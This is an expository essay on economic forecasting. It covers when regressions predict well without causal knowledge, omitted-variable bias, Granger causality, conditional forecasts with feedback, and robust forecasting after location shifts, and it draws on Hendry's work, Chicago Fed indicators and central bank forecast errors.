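In a blog post, Diebold (2014) names two properties an economist might want from such an estimate. An estimator is "P-consistent" if, as the sample grows, its average squared prediction error approaches the lowest that any coefficients could achieve. It is "T-consistent" if its coefficients approach the causal effects of the regressors, which Diebold calls treatment effects. Least squares is almost always P-consistent, because it chooses its coefficients to minimise squared error in the sample, but it is T-consistent only under demanding assumptions. The post's notation blurs the distinction slightly, because Diebold writes the treatment effect as the slope of E[y | x] when it should be the slope of E[y | do(x)].

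### Training places as a signal of weak demand

A version of the labour agency's problem with one confounder shows how far apart the two slopes can be. Let z be the weakness of labour demand in the region, which the analyst cannot observe. Let x be the number of training places and y the unemployment rate, with all three measured as deviations from their averages. Suppose

x = z + v

y = −0.5x + 2z + e,

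where z, v and e are independent of one another and each has a variance of 1. As before, the ministry funds more places when demand is weak. Each unit of places lowers unemployment by half a point, and each unit of weakness in demand raises it by two points.

An analyst who regresses y on x leaves out z. In a large sample, the slope is the true effect plus a term for what x reveals about z:

slope = −0.5 + 2 · Cov(x, z)/Var(x) = −0.5 + 2 · (1/2) = +0.5.

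This is the standard formula for omitted-variable bias. The 2 is the effect of the omitted variable, and the 1/2 is the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included one. The bias is zero only if z has no effect on unemployment or is uncorrelated with places.

The "bias" is useful information for a forecaster. If there are two more units of places than usual, demand is probably one unit weaker than usual, because half the variance of x comes from z. The extra places lower unemployment by one point and the weak demand raises it by two, so unemployment should be one point above average, which is what the regression line predicts. An analyst who used only the true effect of training would predict unemployment one point below average, which is less accurate than ignoring the places altogether.

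The second column of the table gives the variance of the forecast error for each of these approaches while the ministry keeps its funding rule. The third column gives the same variance after the ministry starts to assign places by a lottery unrelated to labour demand, with the variance of places still at 2.

| Forecast of y | Error variance under the old funding rule | Error variance under the lottery |
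|---|---|---|
| Regression slope (0.5x) | 3 | 7 |
| Average, ignoring places (0) | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| True effect (−0.5x) | 5 | 5 |

The regression is the best of the three forecasts under the old rule and the worst under the lottery. Its error under the lottery is −x + 2z + e, whose variance is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. The true effect gives an error of 2z + e under either rule, so its error variance stays at 5. Training and the labour market have not changed; the only difference is that the number of places is no longer related to demand. An analyst who watched only the number of places might not notice, since its average and variance are the same as before. After enough months under the lottery, a new regression would estimate a slope of −0.5.

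Forecasts based on the true effect were poor under the old rule because they accounted for one influence on unemployment but omitted a larger one that usually worked in the opposite direction. Knowing one causal effect exactly therefore does not guarantee a good forecast. To forecast well from causes, the analyst would need both x and z, and the error variance in predicting y would then be 1.

A variable that has no effect on unemployment can also predict it better than places do. Suppose the analyst sees a count of new benefit claims, w = z + n, where n is independent noise with a variance of 1. Under the old rule, a regression of y on w alone has a slope of 0.75 and an error variance of about 2.4, compared with 3 for the regression on places. Using both regressors lowers the error variance only slightly, to 2.3. The coefficient on places is then +1/6, which is closer to the true effect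 but still has the wrong sign. Under the lottery, the error variance of the old regression on claims rises to about 3.6, but it is still more accurate than every forecast in the table because claims still reflect labour demand. How much a regressor's forecasts worsen after a change therefore depends on what the change disrupts, and here the forecasts based on places worsened most, even though places have a causal effect on unemployment.

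### Other ways of scoring a forecast

Squared error is one of several ways to measure forecast accuracy. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) describes it as the most popular measure among academics, followed by absolute error, while businesses often use the error as a percentage of the outcome. Economists tend to use squared error by default for macroeconomic forecasts because, as Hendry (2008) points out in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, the size of an error is seldom clearly linked to the loss it causes.

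The choice of scoring rule affects which number the forecaster should report. Suppose unemployment next month has an 80% chance of being 5% and a 20% chance of being 10%. The mean, 6%, minimises the expected squared error. The median, 5%, minimises the expected absolute error, which is 1 point for a forecast of 5% and 1.6 points for a forecast of 6%. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) concludes that whoever sets a forecasting task should either announce the scoring rule or specify which feature of the distribution they want. Scoring mean forecasts by absolute error is incoherent, because a forecaster who knew the rule would have reported the median.

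If having too few caseworkers costs the agency nine times as much as having too many, and the agency uses the forecast to set caseworker numbers, it should plan for the 90th percentile, which here is 10%.

The conclusion that E[y | x] is the best predictor depends on squared error. A different loss function changes the regression that the forecaster should run, because the best predictor may then be the median or the 90th percentile of y given x instead of the mean. But an analyst can estimate any of these from past data without knowing what causes what.

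Accuracy rankings can depend on how the forecaster expresses the variables. Hendry shows that when a model forecasts several variables more than one period ahead, the model with the smallest squared errors for levels need not have the smallest for changes. This is another reason to decide what a forecast is for before comparing methods.

### The cost of estimating the coefficients

The figures in the table assume that the analyst knows the coefficients. In practice the analyst estimates them from a limited number of months, and the resulting errors make the forecast worse. For a regression with k coefficients, T observations and an error variance of σ², Hendry derives the approximation

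forecast error variance ≈ σ²(1 + k/T).

With one regressor and 60 months of data, this raises the error variance in the training example from 3 to 3.05, so forecasts that use places are still more accurate than forecasts that ignore them. The increase grows with the number of regressors, and the approximation understates it when k is no longer small relative to T. With 50 normally distributed regressors and 100 months, the formula gives an increase of 50%, but the exact figure is slightly more than 100%. A regressor that contains a little real information can therefore make forecasts worse, whether or not it is a cause.

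Estimating a coefficient also helps more at short horizons. Hendry considers a series in which each value equals ρ times the previous one plus a new shock, and compares forecasts that use an estimate of ρ with forecasts that set ρ to zero. As a rough guide, the estimate is worth using h periods ahead if ρ divided by its standard error is larger than h. With ρ = 0.3 and 100 months of data, that ratio is about 3.1, so the estimate improves forecasts for the first three months and makes them slightly worse after that. Hendry adds that the differences are small in simulations and that the rule does not extend easily to larger models.

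When regressors move closely together, it is hard to estimate the causal effect of each one separately, but forecasters can often ignore this problem. Suppose the agency uses both the number of places and its spending on courses, which have always risen and fallen together. The two coefficients may be very imprecise, but the prediction depends on the combined contribution of the two variables, which the analyst can estimate well.

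This holds only while spending and places keep moving together. If the ministry starts buying more expensive courses, spending rises without an increase in places, and the forecast then depends on coefficients that were very hard to estimate separately. In one of Hendry's examples, with 100 observations, the variance of such a rarely seen combination of regressors rises from 0.001 to 0.1. This alone roughly doubles the variance of the forecast error, even though the true coefficients do not change.

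### What has to stay the same

The premise about stability is the most likely to fail. Persistence of the whole joint distribution of x and y would be enough, but the forecaster usually needs less. If E[y | x] is linear and stays the same, the regression still predicts correctly on average even if the typical number of places doubles.

If the relation is curved, however, the best straight line depends on the range of x. Suppose E[y | x] = x². The best line has a slope of 1 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 when x is spread evenly between 1 and 2. A forecaster who fitted a line to the lower range and used it in the upper range would make large errors, even though the conditional expectation had not changed.

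If the underlying structure does not change, even a badly wrong model will forecast about as accurately as it fits the sample. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling*, make this point about large models with many poorly determined coefficients, which may be better or worse than simple ones. They also argue that textbook forecasting theory assumes too much, because it usually takes the process that generates the data to be constant and the forecaster's model to match it. The large forecasting failures of the 1970s and 1980s are hard to explain under those assumptions.

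Causes still have some bearing on forecasting, because a correlation persists only if whatever produces it persists. Hendry notes that an outcome is predictable only if its causes are already "in train", though they may be indirect, and the variable's own past values may be enough to capture them. The analyst can calculate the forecast without a causal model, but may well need some causal knowledge to judge whether to trust it. For example, an analyst who knows that the ministry funds more places in slumps has a reason, which the slope alone does not provide, to expect the upward slope to last as long as the funding rule does.

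### When causal information is certain to help

Hendry asked whether the true causes of an outcome always predict it better than variables that are merely correlated with it. The answer depends on whether the forecaster's model matches the mechanism that generates the data and whether that mechanism changes.

If the model matches the mechanism, causal information always wins. Suppose the forecaster knows every variable that drives the outcome, and how. All that remains in the forecast error is a new shock that nobody could have predicted from the available information, so adding further variables cannot help. Replacing a cause with a proxy leaves the forecasts correct on average but makes them less precise. For a single outcome and a single replaced cause, the error variance rises from ω to

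ω + c²φ,

where ω is the variance of the new shock, c is the effect of the replaced cause, and φ is the variance of the part of that cause that the remaining regressors cannot predict. In the training example, ω is 1 and c is 2. If the analyst has places and benefit claims instead of labour demand itself, φ is 1/3 and the error variance is 1 + 4/3, or about 2.3. With places alone, φ is 1/2 and the error variance is 3, as in the table.

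The result holds even if the mechanism changes, as long as the forecaster's model changes at the same time and in the same way. Hendry regards this as an extremely strong assumption with little relevance to real forecasting.

If the model is wrong but the mechanism stays constant, causal variables still generally improve the forecast. Non-causal variables can also help because they stand in for causes the model omits, as benefit claims do for labour demand.

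When the model is wrong and the mechanism also shifts, as is usual in macroeconomics, Hendry finds no guarantee that causal variables will forecast better than non-causal ones. They may still do so in many cases, but there are counterexamples.

### The exchange-rate and interest-rate example

Hendry's counterexample concerns a country whose output, y, depends on last period's exchange rate, q, until date T₁. After that, perhaps because the country has changed its currency arrangements, output depends on last period's interest rate, r:

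y_t = αq_{t−1} + ε_t up to T₁

y_t = βr_{t−1} + u_t after T₁.

The exchange rate and the interest rate are independent random walks, which means that each one equals its previous value plus an unpredictable change. A forecaster at a later date T suspects that both matter but does not know that there was a switch, and regresses output on both, using all the data. The regression therefore includes the true current cause, r. But the estimated coefficients are averages over the two regimes. Their expected values are approximately Kα on the exchange rate and (1 − K)β on the interest rate, where

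K = T₁(T₁ − 1) / (T(T − 1)).

If the switch came after 80 of 100 periods, K is about 0.64. The regression then gives the exchange rate 64% of its old effect, when it should now have none, and gives the interest rate only 36% of its true effect. On average, the forecast misses output by

−K(αq_{t−1} − βr_{t−1}).

Suppose the exchange-rate term αq is now 110 and the interest-rate term βr is 100. Output should be about 100, but the regression predicts 106.4. If the exchange rate moves further, perhaps because of events in another country, the forecast will move with it, even though output no longer does.

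Another forecaster ignores both variables and predicts that output will equal its last observed value. A few periods after the switch, the error of this forecast is β times the latest change in the interest rate, plus the new shock to output, minus the previous shock. All three average zero, so the forecast is correct on average. It is inefficient because it includes the previous shock, which does not last. If the interest-rate term typically changes by 2 in a period and the shocks to output also have a standard deviation of 2, the last-value forecast has a mean squared error of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The regression's mean squared error is about 6.4² + 4 = 45, even ignoring the uncertainty in its coefficients.

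The result depends on how far apart the two terms are. If αq were 103 instead of 110, the regression would have a mean squared error of about 7.7 and beat the last-value forecast. The regression also improves as data accumulate, with K falling to about 0.25 after 160 periods.

Hendry built the example to show what is possible, and gives several caveats. A forecaster who knew the date of the switch could use the interest rate alone and do better than either method. At the moment of the switch, either forecast might be the more biased. The last-value forecast is also slightly biased given last period's output, because an unusually high value probably contains a positive shock that will not recur. The formula for K requires the two random walks to be independent, with shocks of constant variance. It also approximates the average of a ratio by the ratio of two averages, so in any single sample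 the estimated coefficients could be far from the expected ones.

The last-value forecast is still not a guide to policy, because it contains no policy variable and would predict the same output whatever the central bank did with interest rates. Hendry shows that the same forecasting advantage appears in a broad class of cases where the average level of a series shifts, and concludes that the best forecasting model need not be the best model for policy.

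### Causal predictors in real data

Hendry's results do not show how often causal variables predict better in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied this question in 16 prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came from several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task, they compared machine-learning models that used only the variables they had selected as causes of the outcome to models that used every available variable. The models with every variable were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in the new one, and their accuracy fell no more than that of the causal models between domains.

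We would expect this if the causal models were incomplete and the other variables stood in for the missing causes. Causal variables can still protect a forecast. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* proves that in an adversarial setting, where the new domain may be as unfavourable as the assumptions allow, the best choice is a set of variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every domain. In the training example, places and labour demand together are such a set, because unemployment depends on them in the same way whatever the funding rule. Adding spending on unemployment benefits, an effect of unemployment, might improve the forecast further until the government changed the benefit rules. The two results are compatible because the changes between real domains in the 16 tasks were not chosen to do as much damage as possible.

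### Forecasting US unemployment from claims, searches and surveys

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes a forecast of the US unemployment rate that relies heavily on variables that do not cause unemployment. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) describes the 13 series it uses, which include new claims for unemployment insurance, Google searches about unemployment, online job postings, survey responses on whether jobs are hard to get, and the average forecast of professional economists, collected by Bloomberg. People search for the word "unemployment" more when they have lost their jobs or fear that they will, so searches can rise with unemployment without causing it.

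Brave and colleagues first use a statistical technique, partial least squares, to combine the 13 series into estimates of how fast people are losing jobs, s, and how fast unemployed people are leaving unemployment, f. If both rates stayed where they are, unemployment would settle at s/(s + f). With s at 1.5% a month and f at 30%, for example, that would be about 4.8%. They then predict the change in the official unemployment rate from the change in s/(s + f), using a regression that leans towards predicting no change. The formula is an accounting relation between flows of people, and neither step requires an estimate of the effect of any of the series on unemployment.

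To measure the forecast's accuracy, they recreated the predictions the method would have made one or two days before each official release from January 2018 to March 2026, leaving out the last quarter of 2025 because of the federal government shutdown. The errors are in percentage points of unemployment.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Fed, all 13 series | 0.14 | 0.24 |
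| Chicago Fed, without the Bloomberg consensus | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Chicago Fed, also without insurance claims and official data on hiring and layoffs | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| No change from last month | 0.30 | 1.13 |

These figures come from data that include later revisions. The full model's errors rise slightly, to 0.15 and 0.31, when Brave and colleagues use data as first published wherever they could obtain them. An average error of 0.14 points is small for this series, because the official figure comes from a sample survey, and the 90% margin of error for its monthly change was about 0.22 points in January 2026.

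The size of the improvement depends on the loss function. Compared with the Bloomberg consensus, the full model reduces the mean absolute error by 36% and the root mean squared error by 67%. Squaring the errors gives great weight to a few months in 2020. The US unemployment rate rose by more than ten percentage points in April of that year, and that month alone accounts for over four-fifths of the mean squared error of the no-change forecast. Brave and colleagues found that their model was significantly more accurate than the alternatives for just under two years around the pandemic, and about equally accurate in more normal times. They chose the 13 series after most of these events, so the comparison probably overstates the model's advantage somewhat.

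Most of the accuracy comes from insurance claims, official statistics and the consensus. Without them, the private data still beat a no-change forecast, but only by 11% to 13%, and they do worse than the consensus. Similarly, Tuhkuri (2016) found in *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches* that search data on their own modestly improved predictions of US unemployment, but only over short horizons and in some periods.

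The short forecast horizon makes the stability assumption easy to satisfy. The survey week has already ended when the Chicago Fed makes its final forecast, so the relation between claims and unemployment only has to hold for a month that is mostly over.

Forecasting a year ahead is harder. The best-known example uses the yield curve, the gap between the interest rates on long-term and short-term government bonds. The curve inverts when the short-term rate, usually the lower of the two, rises above the long-term rate, often because investors expect the central bank to cut rates in a downturn. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth*, inversions came before each of the last eight US recessions. The curve has also given three notable false alarms: an inversion in 1966, a very flat curve in 1998, and an inversion from late 2022 to late 2024 that no recession followed.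 In October 2026 the ten-year rate was 0.83 points above the three-month rate, which implied a 10.6% probability of recession a year later. The Cleveland Fed warns against taking such probabilities too literally, partly because some researchers think that changes in international capital flows and inflation expectations have altered what determines the gap.

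## Forecasts that assume a future path for another variable

The Chicago Fed forecasts the current month's unemployment rate from claims and searches that have already happened. Longer-range forecasts usually depend on variables whose values are not known yet. Inflation in two years, for example, will depend partly on next year's oil prices and interest rates. Many central banks and research institutes therefore assume a future path for such variables and forecast the outcome on that path. This is a conditional forecast, and it can be wrong even when the regression is right, because the variables may not follow the assumed path. The outcome itself may even change their path.

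### Three ways to forecast

Suppose that y is a country's inflation rate and x is its wage growth, both as deviations from their usual quarterly rates, and that

y_t = 0.5y_{t−1} + 0.4x_{t−1} + u_t

x_t = 0.3y_{t−1} + v_t.

Firms raise prices a quarter after wages rise, and workers win higher pay a quarter after prices rise. The shocks u and v are unpredictable and independent of each other, each with a variance of 1. *Granger Causality* (Hendry, 2017) uses a more general version of this system to distinguish three ways to forecast y.

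A one-step forecast needs only figures that the forecaster already has, so the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about future wages. At the end of quarter T, the forecast of next quarter's inflation is 0.5y_T + 0.4x_T. If inflation is 2 points above its usual rate and wage growth is 1 point above, the forecast is for inflation 1.4 points above its usual rate.

An unconditional forecast for a later quarter uses the system's own forecasts in place of the missing figures. The second equation predicts wage growth of 0.6 next quarter, so the forecast of inflation two quarters ahead is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.94.

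A conditional forecast replaces the second equation with an assumed path for wages. If the forecaster assumes that wage growth will return to its usual rate next quarter, the forecast of inflation two quarters ahead is 0.7.

Conditional forecasts are convenient because the forecaster doesn't have to model wages or the world oil market. They also look more precise than they are. Four quarters ahead, a forecaster who treats the wage path as certain would calculate an error variance of about 1.33. The true error variance is 1.67, even if the assumed path is the best available forecast of wages. Wages will not follow the path exactly, partly because they respond to inflation.

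### Granger causality and strong exogeneity

Clive Granger, a British economist who shared the 2003 Nobel memorial prize, proposed a definition of causality in 1969 that applies to this kind of response. In a system of two variables, y does not Granger-cause x if

f(x_t | past x, past y) = f(x_t | past x)

in every period. In other words, someone who knows the history of x learns nothing more about the next x from the history of y. In the example, inflation does Granger-cause wage growth, because the coefficient of 0.3 is not zero. Researchers usually test for Granger causality by regressing x on past values of both variables and checking whether the coefficients on past y are jointly different from zero.

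A regressor is weakly exogenous if the conditional model contains all the information about the parameters of interest. It is strongly exogenous if, in addition, the outcome does not Granger-cause it. Wage growth in the example is weakly exogenous for the coefficients 0.5 and 0.4, provided the parameters of the two equations can vary freely, so a forecaster can estimate the inflation equation without modelling wages. But wage growth is not strongly exogenous, because inflation Granger-causes it. The forecaster therefore cannot safely hold its future path fixed when forecasting inflation several quarters ahead.

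Granger's definition relies on the order of events, but one event can come before another without causing it. For example, people buy Christmas cards before Christmas because they know the date. If a researcher tried to predict Christmas from the last few weeks of data, weekly card sales would help a great deal, and a Granger test would find that they "cause" Christmas, even though Christmas would still come if cards were banned. Once the researcher adds the calendar to the regression, card sales have no further predictive value.

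Granger's original definition deals with this by conditioning on all the information in the universe, which would include the calendar. As Hendry points out, no researcher has that information, so a test on a few variables is not a test of Granger's definition. If a third variable drives x and moves closely with y, past y will help predict x even if y has no effect on x. Omitted variables or measurement errors can also hide a real effect. The direction of causation can change over time too. Under the gold standard, movements of money between countries determined their interest rates, while under floating exchange rates, interest rates can affect currency flows. A test that pools both periods may not describe either one correctly. The test also misses effects within the same quarter because it uses only past values.

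Changes in averages can also make an unrelated series significant in a forecasting regression. Suppose two unrelated series each average 2 for the first 50 quarters and 0 for the next 50, and vary independently around those averages with a variance of 1. A researcher who ignores the change and regresses one series on the previous quarter's values of both will get a coefficient of about 1/3 on each, with a t-ratio of about 3.5 on the other series. That coefficient is significant because the other series also helps indicate whether the averages have fallen yet.

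Hendry therefore objects to the many studies that report a causal finding after testing just two variables. The test is more useful to a forecaster who only wants to know whether a fixed path for x is reasonable, because that depends on whether past y helps predict x. Even so, the test may miss important feedback in a short sample.

### How feedback causes an error

Let x̄ be the assumed path of wages and e_H the error of the conditional forecast H quarters ahead. Subtracting the forecast from the true inflation equation gives

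e_H = 0.5e_{H−1} + 0.4(x_{T+H−1} − x̄_{T+H−1}) + u_{T+H}.

Writing a for 0.5 and b for 0.4, and applying the equation repeatedly back to quarter T, gives

e_H = Σ a^j [u_{T+H−j} + b(x_{T+H−1−j} − x̄_{T+H−1−j})], with j running from 0 to H − 1.

If wages follow the assumed path whatever happens to inflation, the second term in the brackets is zero and only the shocks to inflation remain. Hendry argues that this cannot happen when inflation (y) Granger-causes wages (x). An unexpected rise in inflation changes wages, and wages then affect inflation again.

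Suppose a shock raises inflation by one point in quarter T+1. The table shows the shock's effect both when wages respond and when the calculation keeps them on the assumed path.

| Quarter | Effect on inflation if wages respond | Effect with a fixed wage path | Part the fixed path misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T+1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| T+2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| T+3 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| T+4 | 0.245 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
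| T+5 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The shock raises wage growth by 0.3 in T+2, which raises inflation by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in T+3, the shock's first effect on inflation through wages. A forecaster who sees the shock in T+1 and updates the inflation figures but keeps the old wage path will get T+2 right on average and forecast too little inflation from T+3 onwards. Over all later quarters, the forecast leaves out about 25% of the shock's total effect.

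Assuming a path for wages causes fewer problems at short horizons. A forecast for T+1 uses no assumption about wages. A forecast for T+2 needs wage growth in T+1, but that depends on inflation in T, which the forecaster already knows. Feedback from unexpected inflation to wages cannot affect the forecast until T+3.

A path that is wrong for other reasons also causes smaller forecast errors at first. If actual wage growth is always one point above the assumed path, the inflation forecast is too low by 0.4 points two quarters ahead, 0.6 points three quarters ahead and eventually 0.8 points. But the number of safe periods depends on how quickly the variables respond and how long each period is. If wages responded to inflation within the same quarter, the missing 0.12 would appear in T+2. With annual data, most of the feedback in the table would happen within a single period.

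A conditional forecast can appear to answer both what inflation to expect if wage growth turns out higher and what inflation would be if somebody set wage growth higher. With feedback, these questions have different answers. Suppose the forecaster learns that wage growth in T+2 will be one point higher than the system predicts. Putting this figure into the inflation equation raises the forecast for T+3 by 0.4. But wages may be higher because inflation was unexpectedly high in T+1, and taking that into account makes the increase 0.47. The lower figure is the effect of somebody setting wage growth one point higher, if 0.4 is a causal effect and the equation would survive the intervention (which Engle and colleagues called super exogeneity). Without feedback, the two answers would be the same.

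Economists sometimes judge a model by starting it at a past date, supplying the actual values of x and checking how closely the simulated y follows the actual y. Hendry and Jean-François Richard showed in 1982 that this test is invalid when y Granger-causes x. If x is wages and y is inflation, for example, actual wages already reflect the inflation the model is supposed to explain, so even a wrong model can seem to follow inflation closely. A simulation of the true system without shocks, however, soon settles at the average and seems to explain nothing.

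### Wrong assumptions in published forecasts

Whether a fixed path is reasonable depends on the variable. A central bank sets its interest rate partly in response to inflation, so a fixed path rules out a response the bank intends to make. The world oil price hardly depends on inflation in one medium-sized economy. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) states that "Monetary policy cannot influence energy prices". A fixed oil path is therefore less exposed to feedback from inflation, though it can still be far from the actual price.

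In February 2026, the Bank forecast that inflation would return to its 2% target within the year and stay there through 2028. The investment bank Peel Hunt's *BoE preview* describes how this forecast assumed a Brent crude price of around $63 a barrel, based on 15-day averages of forward and futures prices. After the war in Iran disrupted energy markets, the Bank replaced its single forecast in April with three scenarios. Even in the least inflationary scenario, in which oil and gas prices followed the futures markets, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 (Reuters, 2026).

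To measure how much such assumptions matter over many years, Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, collected 1,460 forecasts of annual German GDP growth between 1992 and 2019. Each forecast was for the current or next year, and came from one of twelve institutions, including the Bundesbank, the IMF and several German research institutes. Many of the institutions also published the oil price, exchange rate and growth in world trade they had assumed, though fewer than 700 forecasts came with all three. The study, from the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH), relates the squared error in each GDP forecast to the squared errors in its assumptions.

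Unobserved confounders may affect both kinds of error, so Heinisch and colleagues use an instrument, the average squared assumption error of the other institutions for the same year and horizon. They combine it with machine-learning methods that allow for many control variables and nonlinear relationships. The table gives their estimates for world trade, with the other institutions' trade errors as the instrument.

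| Method | No further controls | Allowing for differences between years |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| Instrumental variables | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| Instrumental variables with machine learning | 0.104 to 0.107 | 0.083 to 0.135 |

An estimate of 0.105 means that an error of 5 percentage points in assumed trade growth adds about 2.6 to the expected squared error in GDP growth, as much as the squared error of a forecast that misses GDP growth by 1.6 points. Heinisch and colleagues conclude that least squares understates the effect of trade errors.

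The instrument probably doesn't isolate that effect completely. In 2009 world trade fell by almost 13% and German GDP by 5%. A financial crisis that surprised every institution about trade could also have surprised them about German investment and bank lending. The instrument would then be related to GDP errors for reasons other than trade. Allowing for differences between years removes some of this common surprise, but forecasts made in January and October of the same year still contain different amounts of it. Squaring the errors also gives a year like 2009 very large weight. The study is good evidence that large errors about trade and GDP occur together, but weaker evidence of how much the right trade figures would have improved the GDP forecasts.

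The results for oil were less clear, and Heinisch and colleagues call the effect ambiguous. Most estimates were positive but small, and in several specifications larger oil errors went with smaller GDP errors.

Central banks also break down their own forecast errors. European Central Bank (ECB) staff made large errors in their inflation projections throughout 2021 and in early 2022. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022), in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, attribute about three-quarters of these errors to wrong assumptions, mainly about energy prices. A later ECB analysis (republished by the business group EACCNY) found that wrong assumptions also explain a large part of the errors in growth projections for most of the period since the pandemic.

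Such breakdowns are easiest to interpret when feedback is weak. Suppose an analyst reruns the wage example with actual instead of assumed wages and counts the improvement as the error due to the wage assumption. After the shock in T+1, the analyst would attribute 0.12 points of the 0.37-point error in T+3 to that assumption, even though wages departed from the path only because inflation did. Euro-area inflation has some influence on world energy prices, but probably too little to explain errors as large as those of 2021.

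Errors in the assumptions can also distract from errors in the model. In a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke recommended that staff report significant errors and their sources, particularly errors not caused by surprises in the usual conditioning variables. The Bank published its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) in response. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks despite its recent errors.

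### Location shifts

A location shift is a change in the average level around which a variable moves. Hendry considers such shifts the main reason economic forecasting models have a poor record, and gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example that most forecasters did not anticipate.

A model with one variable shows why they do so much damage. Suppose inflation has a mean of μ and moves back towards it at a rate that depends on ρ:

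y_t − μ = ρ(y_{t−1} − μ) + e_t.

After the forecaster has estimated this model, the mean changes to μ* and the slope to ρ*. Leaving out the new shocks, the forecast error h quarters ahead is

(1 − ρ*^h)(μ* − μ) + (ρ*^h − ρ^h)(y_T − μ).

If μ is 2%, μ* is 5%, and the slope stays at 0.5, the forecast is too low by 1.5 points one quarter ahead and 2.25 points two quarters ahead, and the error approaches 3 points at long horizons. If only the slope changes, from 0.5 to 0.8, the first term is zero, and the second is also zero if inflation starts at its mean. If inflation starts one point above its mean, the forecast is too low by 0.3 points one quarter ahead, but the error eventually fades. Forecasts that start below the mean have the opposite error, so these errors average out over many starting points.

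Hendry extends this calculation to systems with many variables and lists every source of forecast error.

| Source of error | Does it bias forecasts on average? |
|---|---|
| The long-run mean changes | Yes |
| The model has the wrong long-run mean | Yes, but estimation usually prevents this |
| The slopes change | No, unless the change also moves the mean |
| The model has the wrong slopes | No |
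| Estimates of the slopes or the mean are imprecise | Usually very little |
| The latest figures are wrong | No, if they are right on average |
| New shocks occur | No |

Estimation usually prevents a wrong mean because most methods make the errors average zero within the sample. Changing the slope seems to affect only persistence, but it can also cause a location shift by moving the mean. In the model y_t = 1 + 0.5y_{t−1} + e_t, the mean is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Raising the slope to 0.8 while leaving the constant at 1 moves the mean to 5.

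Some models keep making the same error long after a shift. The forecaster who still uses the old mean of 2% and a slope of 0.5 keeps predicting that inflation will fall halfway back to 2%, and so underpredicts it by an average of 1.5 points. Error-correction models have the same weakness if their long-run relation shifts.

### Robust forecasts after a shift

Almost any statistical method will miss a shift when it happens, but a forecaster can adapt quickly afterwards. One way is differencing, or modelling changes instead of levels. The simplest version is the last-value forecast, which did well in Hendry's exchange-rate example. Another is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the model has just underpredicted inflation by 1.5 points, the forecaster raises the next forecast by 1.5 points.

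Both methods add to forecast error in quiet times. The table shows the mean squared errors of forecasts one quarter ahead, with a slope of 0.5 and shocks of variance 1. The last column applies once inflation has settled around its new mean.

| Forecast | No shift | After the mean has risen from 2% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 3.25 |
| Original model with intercept correction | 2 | 2 |
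| Latest value | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The intercept correction removes the bias of 1.5 points but carries the latest shock into the next forecast. This doubles the error variance, so the correction is worthwhile only if the squared bias is larger than the variance of the shocks. At longer horizons, intercept corrections can raise the error variance much more. Using the latest value as the forecast does better here because inflation is fairly persistent. In the first quarter after the shift, this forecast still underpredicts by 0.75 points on average, half as much as the original model.

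Sometimes a combination of variables does not shift even though the individual variables do. If average inflation and average wage growth both rise from 2% to 5%, the gap between them stays the same and remains predictable even though neither variable is. Hendry calls this co-breaking. It gives causal knowledge a role in forecasting again, because two variables are more likely to keep shifting together if one affects the other than if they only moved together in the past.

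A forecaster can decide when to adapt by watching for errors that keep the same sign. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, use runs of large and growing errors of one sign to detect that a trend has changed and to estimate the new trend. They found that rapid updating would have substantially improved on the Bank's projections, and they think slow reactions, as well as unpredictable shocks, contributed to the Bank's errors. However, they applied the method knowing what had happened, whereas a forecaster in 2021 would have had to decide whether the first few errors reflected a new trend or a passing shock.

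### Choosing regressors that are hard to forecast

The usual advice on which regressors to include assumes that the forecaster will know their values. Omitting a regressor with coefficient β adds β²Var(x) to the mean squared forecast error, while estimating its coefficient from T observations adds about σ²/T. Including it therefore lowers the error if Tβ²Var(x)/σ² exceeds 1, which roughly means an expected t-ratio above 1. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is about 2, so a forecaster should often keep regressors that a researcher testing a theory would drop.

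Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, examined whether this rule still applies when the averages of the regressors shift and the forecaster must also predict their values. They found that it does, but that how the forecaster predicts the regressors often matters more than which ones the model includes. The table gives some of their results as the ratio of the mean squared error without a regressor to the mean squared error with it. A ratio above 1 means that leaving the regressor out makes the forecast worse.

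| Situation | Irrelevant regressor (expected t-ratio 0) | Important regressor (expected t-ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift, future value known | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Shift after the forecast, future value known | 0.83 | 3.72 |
| Shift after the forecast, regressor predicted by its past average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift just before the forecast, regressor predicted by its past average | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Shift just before the forecast, regressor predicted by its latest value | 0.93 | 1.66 |

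When a regressor's average shifts unexpectedly, including the regressor doesn't improve the forecast, even if it is important. The forecaster predicts that it will be at its old average, which gives the same forecast as leaving it out, so the shift causes the same large error either way. If the shift has already happened, the regressor's latest value reflects it, and including the regressor becomes useful. But predicting regressors by their latest values makes forecasts worse if nothing has shifted or the shift is still to come.

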